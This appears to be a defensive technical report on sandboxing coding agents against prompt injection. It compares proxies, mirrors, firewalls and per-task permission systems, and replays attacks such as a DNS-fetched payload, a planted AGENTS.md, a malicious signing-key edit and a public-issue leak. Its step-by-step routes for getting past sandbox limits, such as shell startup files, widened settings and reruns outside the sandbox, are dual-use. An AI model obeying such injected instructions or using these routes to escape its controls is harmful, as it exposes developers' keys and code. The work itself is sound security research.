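A proxy can limit what an allowed domain permits by examining what each request does. The simplest improvement, which doesn't require reading the traffic, is to restrict which programs may contact each destination. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source sandbox, does this. It can let the package manager connect to the registry but block direct connections from a script the agent has just written. The script may still be able to start the package manager and have it send the data. Similarly, if the agent is allowed to use Git with GitHub, an injected instruction can make the agent use Git to send data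 out.

More precise rules depend on the contents of the request, such as the page requested, the account used and whether the request would change anything. Most of that is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it first, as some credential-injecting proxies do. OpenShell can decrypt requests to web services and apply rules to individual paths on a site. A team could let the agent download from one GitHub repository and block its requests to the rest of GitHub.

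Decryption has drawbacks. Some programs refuse the proxy's certificate or need separate configuration to trust it. Some Go tools can't verify connections in Claude Code's macOS sandbox, and when a proxy decrypts the traffic, Anthropic's fix is a setting that weakens the sandbox's network isolation. The proxy can also read every password and private file that passes through it, which makes it a more valuable target. And someone has to write rules for each service and revise them when the service changes.

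Replacing the proxy can also remove protections. Claude Code lets a user substitute a proxy that inspects traffic, but its own domain lists, approval prompts and check on local addresses then stop applying to that traffic, so the new proxy has to replace them. Claude Code uses two proxy ports for different kinds of traffic, and a sandboxed command can connect to either. If the user replaces only one, the lists on the other don't limit what a command can reach through the replacement. Claude Code also has an experimental option to decrypt traffic in its built-in proxy, but it uses this to insert credentials, not to filter content.

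Rules that check a request's content are less reliable than rules that check which account or repository it involves. A proxy that searches uploads for text resembling an access key will miss the key if the agent encodes or encrypts it first. Cowork's fix only checks whether the request carries the right token, so it doesn't have to recognise stolen data. The Git proxy in Claude Code on the web similarly checks which repository a request concerns. Where a service lets the proxy check the account or repository, that is usually the rule to write first.

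### Internal package mirrors

A company can block the sandbox's access to public registries such as npm and PyPI and let it download packages from a mirror, a company server that stores copies of the packages its developers use. The agent can't publish a package to an attacker's account through the mirror if the mirror only serves downloads. If staff choose which packages the mirror stores, an injected instruction can't make the agent install one that the attacker has just uploaded.

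A mirror can also delay accepting new versions. A one-day delay would have kept out the unauthorised version of Cline, which was available for only about eight hours. The delay also holds back security fixes, so somebody has to be able to make exceptions quickly.

The main drawback is the labour. Someone has to run the server, add packages when developers ask for them and keep several languages' registries up to date. An agent that tries to use a library the server doesn't have will fail until a person approves the library. This work may be routine for a company with hundreds of developers, and many already have such a server. It is a lot of work for someone working alone, who could instead install the project's dependencies beforehand and run the agent with the network off.

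Many mirrors save work by fetching any package from the public registry the first time somebody requests it. That gives up much of the protection, because the mirror will also fetch an attacker's packages. It also leaves a covert channel, in Lampson's sense, so information can get out through a server that seems to allow only downloads. If an attacker has published several harmless packages and the registry shows download counts, the agent can leak a few bits through its choice of which to install. This would be slow and unreliable, and few attackers would bother while easier routes exist.

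A mirror also has to be the only source the package manager can use. If the sandbox permits connections only to the company's mirror, a skill like the one from Trail of Bits can't redirect package downloads to another server, regardless of any claims in its text about company policy.

### A second firewall

Both of Guan's flaws left the sandbox with no other limit on network traffic. A firewall outside the agent's machine, such as a rule in the company's network or in the cloud provider's settings, could have blocked the same connections. That firewall has to check connections independently of the sandbox's proxy, because a second copy of the same proxy would have misread the same hostname.

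Such a firewall would not have stopped the Cowork upload, because its list would also have included Anthropic's API. Formal points out that a firewall that filters by network address can't see individual requests, so data can still leave through packages and gists. Many sites also share an address, and a large service may change its addresses without notice, so a strict list will sometimes block a permitted service, while a loose one will allow traffic to unrelated sites. The firewall also needs a rule for DNS, because otherwise a lookup can still carry a key out.

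This arrangement suits agents that run on a separate virtual machine or cloud server, where the firewall's list can be short. On a developer's laptop, the agent's traffic comes from the same machine as the developer's browser, email and video calls. A firewall elsewhere on the network can't easily distinguish the agent's traffic from the rest, so it has to allow everything the developer needs.

A company that already sends its traffic through a central proxy can use that proxy as the second check. Claude Code first applies its own list and then forwards allowed connections to the company's proxy. Because the company's proxy looks up the hostname, Claude Code no longer checks whether the name leads to a local address, and the company has to add that rule itself. Each new destination needs an entry in both places. When a build fails, the developer may have to find out which of the two blocked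 it and wait for another team to change the rule.

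## Can permissions be fitted to each task and each agent?

A sandbox policy that lasts a whole session has to permit everything any step needs. To fix a failing test, a coding agent has to read the tests, run them and edit the source code, so the policy permits all three throughout. The agent can therefore edit source code even while reading test output that a stranger may have written, when it doesn't need to edit anything.

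In some harnesses, an orchestrator can plan the work and delegate parts of it to sub-agents, so that one sub-agent reads untrusted output while another makes the edits. This division adds little safety if both run under the same policy, because the agent that reads an injected instruction also has permission to carry it out.

### How CapScope assigns permissions

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, an extension for the open-source coding agent Pi, to give each agent its own permissions. A capability in CapScope, written Cap[e, φ], covers a tool call if the call has effect e (reading, writing or executing) and its details meet the condition φ. For example, Cap[write, "the path is inside src/"] covers only edits to files in the source folder.

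For files, the harness resolves symbolic links before it tests the path. For commands, it splits a compound command into parts and checks each one, so permission to run the test program pytest doesn't let an agent add another command after it. The harness keeps all capabilities outside the model's context, where injected text can't alter them, and uses them as follows:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate language-model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the job will need.
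2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling, which is the most that any agent may do in the session. The orchestrator gets its own capabilities, which may only allow reading.
3. When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it proposes capabilities for the sub-agent. The harness adds any that the sub-agent's role requires, then drops whatever the ceiling doesn't cover.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks whether the agent making the call has a capability that covers it. If not, the harness refuses the call and tells the model.

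Delegation can only narrow a permission. Cap[e, φ′] fits within Cap[e, φ] if every call that meets φ′ also meets φ, so the harness can reduce access from the source folder to one file but not the reverse. The harness sets a ceiling on permissions before it reads the project, and nothing an agent reads later can raise it. The user can approve an extra capability during the session, but this option was turned off for the experiment.

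Hardy's capabilities each identified a particular file. In CapScope, the model still outputs a file name, and the harness checks whether that name is permitted. CapScope may therefore still have some of the mismatches between names and files that Commey describes, such as those involving hard links.

### A test runner that can't edit source code

The signing-key attack shows the difference this makes. Suppose the orchestrator gives the tests to a runner and the login repair to a patcher. The runner may read the tests and run pytest. The test output then tells it to put the attacker's key in a source file:

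| Runner's tool call | General denylist | One policy for the whole task | CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run the tests, whose output contains the injection | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write the attacker's key to a source file | Allowed, because no rule names the file | Allowed, because the repair involves editing source files | Refused, because the runner can't write |

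The attacker has two other ways to succeed. The runner may report the requested change to the orchestrator, which could mistake it for part of the repair and pass it to the patcher. The attacker's test file could also change the key directly when pytest runs it, because CapScope, like other command rules, doesn't control what an approved test command does. So the runner's commands also need a sandbox that makes the source folder read-only.

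### The CapScope experiment

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing set of tests. For each project, they wrote an injected instruction and placed it in a README, an agent instruction file (AGENTS.md), a skill, a source comment or the test output. The instruction told the agent to run a utility in the project or write to a project file. Either action could be legitimate in another task, but here it left a marker that fixing the bug would never produce.

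The experiment compared four conditions, with three trials of every combination, for a total of 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs. The same four agents did the work in each run: an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests.

| Condition | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| General denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
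| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The denylist made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary project work. Writing a policy for each task helped, but the attack still worked 44 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval about 33 to 55 per cent). With CapScope it worked 4 per cent of the time (about 1.4 to 11.1 per cent). These intervals treat the runs as independent, but the runs share five bugs and five sets of instructions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

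Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of 75 runs, but the harness allowed it in three.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, in 15 runs using that file. With so few runs, the true success rate for this file could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 45 per cent. An attack can get through if a sub-agent's permission is broader than its subtask, such as access to a whole folder when the subtask concerns one file. Injected text can also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants. The second explanation fits an instruction file well, because the orchestrator reads it before delegating anything. But the orchestrator also read the README and the skill, and no attack through those succeeded. In either case, the ceiling has to allow the action, so a tighter ceiling would have reduced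 the risk.

CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the agents with no policy, a difference too small to mean much. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source code. In two more, the runner found the right edit but the patcher never received it. The other three ended with passing tests but ran out of time. CapScope had a clearer effect on speed, more than doubling the mean time, partly because the model often repeated refused actions. It repeated the injected action in 27 of the 34 runs where it proposed it.

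The researchers don't claim that CapScope keeps data confidential, because an agent can copy the contents of a file it may read into one it may write. Its search commands can also read outside the permitted folders. Nor do they claim that it prevents misuse of a permission the agent needs. The experiment left out instructions hidden in file names, which matters because the model that predicts the permissions receives those names as input. It also used only one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and included no large or long-running jobs.

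### Permissions enforced by a small kernel

A bug in CapScope's harness could let a forbidden call through. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) instead uses seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines, to refuse calls. For certain configurations, computer-checked proofs show that a program on seL4 can change only what its capabilities allow. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment, and an agent can call a tool only if the designer has given it a channel to that tool. An agent with no channel to the payment tool cannot name it, which is close to what Hardy wanted.

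Alhindi tested this on the banking and office chat (Slack) tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads. None of these are coding tasks. With every function available, attacks succeeded in 46 to 49 per cent of cases across three runs. When the agent had channels only to the functions its task needed, they succeeded in 6 to 7 per cent.

The drop came from the choice of permissions, and an ordinary harness that refused the same calls would presumably have produced similar figures. seL4 offers better assurance that an attacker can't get around the refusals, but the prototype didn't fully provide it because it ran a debug version of the kernel on an emulator, which the proofs don't cover.

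Every attack that succeeded under the limits used only functions that the user's task needed. About half used the payment function to pay the attacker. Alhindi's capabilities specify which function an agent may call but not whom it may pay. CapScope's conditions can restrict such details, but only if somebody knows the right recipient or file in advance.

He also replaced the model with a script that attempted every call an attack required. The script succeeded in 67 of 249 cases, or 27 per cent. This figure better shows what the permissions prevent on their own, because the 6 to 7 per cent also reflects how often the model, GPT-4o mini, failed to complete an attack.

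Task completion without an attack fell from 68 to 58 per cent. Alhindi reports that the difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real loss of 10 points. He also took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions. Someone writing them without a solution to copy would probably grant more, and more attacks would then succeed.

### Permissions that are safe separately but not together

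Dividing permissions among agents can give a false sense of safety if the agents pass text to one another. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small company's suppliers, in which one read email, another checked invoices, and others approved and made payments. He applied Meta's Rule of Two, under which an agent should have no more than two of three things: untrusted input, private data, and the ability to change or send something. Each agent followed the rule, but the team broke it because text from an email could reach agents that saw private records and could act.

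He then sent the team a supplier's invoice containing a planted note about a change of bank account. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinator, and in seven the coordinator changed the supplier's account details. When he replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, neither happened in any of 40 runs.

A coding team could do something similar with test results. If the orchestrator needs only the names of the failing tests and the line numbers, an ordinary program can extract them, so the orchestrator never has to read the full output. But the patcher will often need the error messages, which an attacker can write.

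### Testing whether a task needs a permission

Developers can find out by experiment which permissions a task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) calls an action unnecessary if the agent can still complete the user's task without it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the permissions a project's instruction files request.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and an instruction file also tells it to upload an archive to an outside server. The Aletheia program uses a language model to translate the upload instruction into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server. It runs the agent with all three and tests the resulting code. It then restores the project, removes one permission and runs the agent again with the instruction still in place. If the code passes both times,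 and the removal reduced what the agent could access, the task didn't need that permission. Testing n permissions takes n + 1 runs.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in its test and three of 85 harmless ones. On the harmless files, it took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per file. Every test used the same model and the same task, renaming a function, which limits what the results show. Renaming a function needs little beyond permission to edit the file, so almost any additional request will seem unnecessary, even a legitimate instruction to publish the documentation. A team would have to test its instruction files against the range of work they are meant for.

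The method has an advantage over scanning when a payload arrives at runtime. If an instruction sends the agent to an outside page and the task succeeds without that connection, Aletheia can flag the connection while the page is still harmless.

Removing each permission on its own, then restoring it before testing the next, doesn't find the smallest set that works. An agent with two editing tools can work without either one, so both look unnecessary, but it still needs one of them. A developer could instead leave each unneeded permission out while testing the next. This takes about the same number of runs and ends with a set that worked in at least one run, although the result depends on the order of removal. Agents sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, so a failed run is weak evidence that a permission is necessary, and it makes sense to repeat the run before keeping the permission.

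### Withdrawing a permission after use

An agent may need a permission for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that grants such permissions on request and then withdraws them. In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a file and later finds that a second file needs the same change. The task's contract, written before the agent starts, lists the second file as available on request, so PORTICO gives the agent a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and that kind of access. PORTICO cancels the handle when the tests pass.

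The signal to cancel or renew a permission has to come from something an injected instruction can't fake. PORTICO accepts the results of tests it started itself, a change of phase in the workflow, or a person's decision, but not the model's statement that the subtask is finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. When the agent tried to reuse a permission after the subtask ended, PORTICO blocked it in all 10 runs, and the other version allowed it in all 10. In six further cases, a contaminated instruction told the model to reuse an old permission to write a file, change Git data or contact a server. All six actions succeeded in the version without withdrawal, and none succeeded in PORTICO. The test designs practically guarantee these outcomes, so the results confirm that withdrawal works but don't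 show how often real attacks depend on old permissions.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in some released products, a user's approval in one task can remain valid in later tasks and sessions, after the reason for it has gone. In Commey's ZTAC, by contrast, an approval expires, covers one request on one particular file, and works only once.

### Predicting what a task will need

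Developers often don't know at the start what a task will involve. A bug that seems to be in one file may turn out to be in another, or a test may need a service nobody mentioned. Permissions that are too narrow stop the agent from finishing, but permissions wide enough for every possibility do little to limit an attacker.

CapScope's experiment gives some reason for optimism, since missing permissions caused only two failures in 75 repairs. But each project was small and had one bug, so it was fairly easy to predict which permissions each repair would need. Santos-Grueiro chose harder cases, in which many tasks needed files outside the initial permissions. Agents completed 21 per cent of runs with a fixed narrow set, 87 per cent when they could request more, and 97 per cent with a broad allowlist. Requests recovered most of the lost work, but only because whoever wrote each contract had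 already listed what the agent might ask for. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write a contract. In separate trials, withdrawing permissions also stopped some legitimate work. Agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with withdrawal and all 42 without it.

A language model can write the policy instead, with mixed results. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured five defences on AgentDojo's 97 tasks by asking each whether it would allow calls that the task didn't need. They weighted the calls by potential harm, so that an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary read. They also measured how many tasks an agent completed with and without each defence. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions:

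| Defence | How it decides | Unneeded access left open | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | Writes a policy once, before the task | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| CaMeL | Plans first, then tracks where each value came from | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | Judges each call against the user's request | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Progent | Writes a policy, then updates it as results arrive | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
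| Claude Code's auto mode | Judges each call with a classifier | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

AC4A and Progent left about the same amount of unneeded access open, but AC4A lowered task completion by 35 points, while Progent didn't lower it. The objection therefore applies much more to some designs than to others. Auto mode's figure comes from a smaller set of calls, which weren't from the coding tasks it is meant for.

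Progent's policy updates helped mainly by removing unneeded access. When the researchers froze its first policy, unneeded access rose from 10.3 to 16.1 per cent, while the share of necessary calls it allowed hardly changed. Once the agent has found the right file, for example, Progent can block access to the others. However, its updates depend on results that an attacker may have written. CapScope avoids this by fixing its permission ceiling first. Bouras and colleagues note that Progent narrows permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them, which limits what an attacker could gain from an update.

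A policy's level of detail also affects how much unneeded access it leaves open. An allowlist naming only the functions each task needed left 35.5 per cent of that access open. Also fixing the exact arguments reduced this to 0.2 per cent, but Sharma and colleagues took those arguments from the benchmark's solutions, which no developer has before the work begins.

A fixed policy for every task also has a drawback, because it can keep agents from completing some tasks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models, each with a harness, on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy limited the network to a list of domains, made most of the disk read-only and removed administrator rights. It made seven tasks impossible and lowered the success rate on the other 82 from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9. The study didn't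 measure how well the policy would stop an attack.

Most of that loss was predictable. The researchers ran each task's known solution under the policy before testing any agent. Agents' success rate fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent on the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, but from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent on the 32 that needed a different one. A team with recurring jobs, such as updating libraries or sorting issues, can run the same check on its finished work and add any missing permissions.

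New kinds of work have no earlier solution to test, so the agent needs a way to ask for more permissions. The agents in this study rarely stopped early when the policy blocked them. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, often after the agent had tried to build its own replacement for what was blocked. The agents were not told about the policy and saw only ordinary error messages. A harness can do better by naming the missing permission, as Cursor's does, and letting the agent request it.

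## Which restrictions stop a real attack, and what harm remains?

An attack on a coding agent follows a path from the planted instruction to something of value, such as a cloud key or the code a company releases. In 0DIN's clean-repository attack, Claude Code ran a setup script, the script fetched a command through DNS, and the command opened a connection that let the attacker read the developer's keys. An attacker who wanted to return later would also need to leave something on the machine that will run again.

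A restriction helps if it removes a step the attacker can't replace. Stealing data requires reading it and sending it out, so blocking either one is enough if the block covers every route.

### Replaying the clean-repository attack

Most users of coding agents run no sandbox, according to anecdotal evidence in *SideKernel* (2026). Hall and Engelbrecht don't report a run inside one, so the outcomes with limits in place have to come from the documented rules of Claude Code's sandbox. The replay uses five settings:

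- No limits: the sandbox is off.
- File limits only: commands can write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, but they can read most of the disk and contact any server.
- Network limits only: commands can read and change any file the user can, but they can contact only the Python package registry, which the project needs to install its libraries.
- Both: the same file and network limits together.
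- Both, with no secrets: the developer has also removed keys from the commands' environment and blocked reads of personal files.

"D" marks an outcome that Hall and Engelbrecht or Anthropic document, and "I" marks an inference. Where the payload doesn't arrive, the last three columns show what hostile code could do if it got in some other way.

| Setting | Does the payload arrive? | Does it run? | What could it read? | What could it send? | What could outlast the session? |
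|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Yes (D) | Yes, as the user (D) | Everything the user can (D) | Anything, to any server (D) | A login key, scheduled job or backdoor (D) |
| File limits only | Yes (I) | Yes, in the sandbox (I) | Most of the disk and the environment (D) | Anything, to any server (I) | Changes to the project (D); stolen keys (I) |
| Network limits only | No (I) | No (I) | Everything the user can (D) | Data to the registry only, at first (D) | A backdoor that can use the open network (D) |
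| Both | No (I) | No (I) | Most of the disk and the environment (D) | Data to the registry only (D) | Changes to the project (D) |
| Both, with no secrets | No (I) | No (I) | The project and system files (D) | Data to the registry only (D) | Changes to the project (D) |

The network limits block the script's direct DNS query, so it never receives the attacker's command. The script as published would still report that the environment was ready, so the developer might never learn that anything had failed.

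If the sandbox limits only file access, the attacker gets a working command line inside it. This lets the attacker examine the controls directly and try to escape, as NVIDIA points out, whereas a script can only try what its author anticipated.

### Do file and network limits need each other?

Anthropic says that effective sandboxing requires both network and file isolation. Without network isolation, a hijacked agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

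The replay supports the first half of the claim. File limits alone would stop the attacker from adding a login key or a scheduled job, but the theft would work almost as it did with no sandbox.

This attack doesn't demonstrate the second half, because network limits alone keep the payload out. The second half matters when hostile code arrives another way, such as inside a library from the registry. That code could add a line to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next terminal would run that line outside the sandbox, with unrestricted network access. The code could also change Claude Code's settings to widen its access in a later session.

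Anthropic nevertheless offers a network-only setting for people who mainly want to control where commands connect. It advises them to use the setting only for work they trust not to extend its own access. A repository's settings can't turn it on.

An open network can also undo file limits if a service on the host accepts requests from the sandbox, as Docker's did in Lisichkin's escapes. Anthropic's claim therefore holds against an attacker who adapts. However, network limits alone would have stopped this attack, while file limits alone would not, so a developer who can set up only one today should start with network limits.

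### Changing the attack

Three changes to the attack would give different results. Every entry in this table is an inference, and "full control" means control of the developer's account.

| Setting | Payload already in the repository | The same, with GitHub also allowed | User approves a rerun outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Full control, as before | Full control | No sandbox to leave |
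| File limits only | Theft and harm to the project, as before | The same | Full control |
| Network limits only | A backdoor on the host, then full control | Full control, with immediate theft | Full control |
| Both | Harm to the project | Theft of readable files and keys as well | Full control |
| Both, with no secrets | Harm to the project | Theft of the project's code as well | Full control |

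If an attacker puts the payload in the repository, a scanner can find it, but the payload runs under every setting because it doesn't have to be downloaded.

If the developer has allowed GitHub, the hostile code can upload files to the attacker's account there, as Claude sent files through Anthropic's API in the Cowork case. With both limits on, the loss depends on what the code can read, which could include every readable key. Removing the secrets limits the loss to the project's source code, which may still be valuable.

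The script's DNS query never reaches the proxy, so the developer wouldn't see a request to approve a domain. The most damage occurs if the developer agrees to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The command can then also read the hidden keys, because the sandbox's credential settings apply only to sandboxed commands.

In Claude Code, an old approval can also let a command out of the sandbox, because an allow rule that matches the command approves rerunning it outside without a new prompt. NVIDIA recommends asking for new approval every time an action would break the sandbox's limits. Claude Code's strict sandbox mode goes further and turns off these reruns. If the agent runs in a separate virtual machine that doesn't contain the developer's keys, those keys stay safe even if the developer approves the wrong thing.

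Some field evidence supports removing secrets even when the network is closed. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of test attacks by the company's AI Red Team. Strict network limits slowed the team down and made its attacks less reliable, because it had to do everything through the agent. But even when the team couldn't open its own connection, it could often persuade the agent to reveal keys in the chat. NVIDIA gives no success rates, and most of the agents were connected to chat, where the attackers could read the replies. That route doesn't exist if only the developer sees the conversation, though an agent that posts public comments could leak keys in a similar way.

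### A flaw planted in the product

The agent can change the project under all five settings, because that is its job. An injected instruction can therefore make it add a flaw to the product. In the signing-key example from Bouras and colleagues, one edit to a source file is enough, and the attacker benefits when the company releases the code.

Anthropic warns that any sandbox with a writable project folder leaves the project's code open to harmful changes. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance doesn't cover manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility. A sandbox can control which files the agent changes, but judging whether a change is harmful requires knowing what the developer wanted. Reviewers and tests can at least partly make that judgement, and separate release permissions give them time to do so before the code reaches users.

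Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, measured how well AI reviewers catch flaws planted on purpose. AI attackers did maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries, hid a memory bug in it and wrote an input that triggered the bug. Three reviewing agents, whose instructions were to look for bugs of this kind, examined each change and repaired what they found. The researchers then tried the trigger again on the repaired code. The table shows how often it still worked:

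| Where the attacker hid the bug | Valid attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one change, written from a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| In one change, with the project's real fix as a model | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| Across a history of 50 to 199 changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

An agent that obeys an injected instruction during a single task most resembles the first row, where the reviewers missed very little. The last row is closer to a patient insider, because the attacker could rewrite earlier changes throughout the history. But an attacker who has studied the project could prepare a convincing flaw in advance and include it in the injected text, so it may be safer to plan for the middle row.

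Reviewers also caught fewer attacks when they had more to read. Sonnet 5 caught 90 per cent of the same 143 attacks when it saw only the edited changes and the changes that depended on them, and 80 per cent when it saw the whole history. That is a reason to have agents submit small changes and to review each one separately.

The Claude reviewers mostly failed by approving the attack. In 79 of its 100 misses, GPT-6-Sol rejected the change but then repaired the wrong code. If a team had discarded every change GPT-6-Sol rejected, at most 21 of the 1,088 attacks (about 2 per cent) would have survived.

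Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, found a similar gap. Two reviewing systems blocked nearly the same share of 31 malicious pull requests, but one correctly identified 1.38 times as many of the flaws as the other. After a suspected injection, it is therefore safer to discard the change and redo the task without the planted text than to ask an agent to repair the change. It is unclear how much harmless work this policy would discard, because Yang, Lee and colleagues didn't measure how often their reviewers rejected harmless changes.

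A second reviewer from another company helps too. GPT-6-Sol caught 69 per cent of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, and fewer than 3 per cent got past all three reviewers.

Results on real flaws are less encouraging. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 changes that had accidentally introduced vulnerabilities into Firefox, OpenSSL and other major projects. The models found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of them. In 68 per cent of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. This was a harder test because all the flaws had got past the projects' own checks and a model earned credit only for explaining the cause correctly. Neither study included a change like the forged signing key, which a reviewer could catch only by knowing that nobody had replaced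 the real key.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents and found no recorded review for 61 per cent. A person took part in reviewing only 16 per cent. The type of project explains much of this. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29 per cent of the agents' requests and 35 per cent of the people's went unreviewed, and a person reviewed about 30 per cent of each. Projects don't necessarily accept the requests they leave unreviewed, but given these numbers, it is unsafe to assume that a person will look at an agent's work.

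### What tests and release permissions add

A project's existing tests offer limited protection because they check behaviour that somebody thought to specify, and a planted flaw can leave all of it intact. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), earlier benchmark research had shown that code can pass its tests and still be vulnerable. In the CyberDual experiment, reviewers ran the project's test suite more often in the reviews that missed an attack than in those that caught it, and the suite passed in most of those misses.

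New tests aimed at the changed code look more useful. Sonnet 5 wrote no test input of its own in 60 per cent of the cases it missed, compared with 27 per cent of those it caught. Part of that difference may arise because a reviewer that suspects a problem is more likely to test for it.

An agent that can edit the tests can also weaken them. Some of the real fixes in the experiment came with a new test. When an attacker imitated one of these fixes but left out the test, the attack got past Sonnet 5 in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent when the attacker kept every line of the test. A team should treat a missing or deleted test as a warning, and keep its most important tests where the agent can't change them. One such test could check the signing key against the real key's fingerprint.

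With separate release permissions, the agent can propose a change but can't publish it. A person or another job publishes it, using credentials the agent never holds. This gives somebody a chance to find a flaw before it reaches users, but doesn't detect the flaw itself. It stops working if the person approves everything, or if the agent can influence the publishing job, as an attacker could through Cline's shared cache.

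### Which setting suits whom

A developer working on a trusted project should use the command sandbox with both limits on. Anthropic recommends it for everyday work, and it needs little setup on macOS or Linux. Even a trusted project contains text from strangers in its libraries and bug reports, so the developer should also hide keys from commands, keep the list of allowed domains short, and turn off reruns outside the sandbox if the work can be done without them. The agent's changes should go through the project's normal review before release.

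For a stranger's repository, a disposable virtual machine or container is the better choice, with no secrets in it and a network connection only to the package registry. Anthropic's cloud sessions provide a virtual machine without any setup. The command sandbox is weaker here because a repository can include its own Claude Code settings, and some of these loosen the sandbox, for instance by listing commands to run outside it. Claude Code ignores such settings if an administrator has turned off reruns or the user turns them off with a command-line option at startup, but not if the user does so in the ordinary settings file. Someone who only wants to know what the code does can block shell commands and web access and have the agent read it.

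An unattended agent in a build system needs the strictest setting, because nobody is watching it and strangers can often send it text. The boundary should surround the whole agent, not just its commands. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes one such design, called Agentic Workflows:

1. The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall. Separate containers hold the tokens for the model and for GitHub.
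2. The agent can read from GitHub but can't change anything there. It can only save proposed changes, such as a comment or a pull request.
3. After the agent exits, ordinary programs check the proposals. They refuse types of change that the workflow's author didn't allow, enforce a maximum number and remove secrets and unwanted links.
4. A separate job with limited permissions then makes the remaining changes, GitHub explains.

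These checks cover the kind and number of changes, and whether there is unwanted content. They don't establish that the code in a pull request is correct, so someone still has to review it.

The design also depends on how much the agent can read. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. The attack used a planted public issue to direct a workflow agent that could read private repositories and leak their data in public comments. Aident is a vendor giving security advice, but the permissions it describes are clearly enough for theft. An agent that answers public issues should have a token for only the repository where those issues are posted, and no access to private ones.
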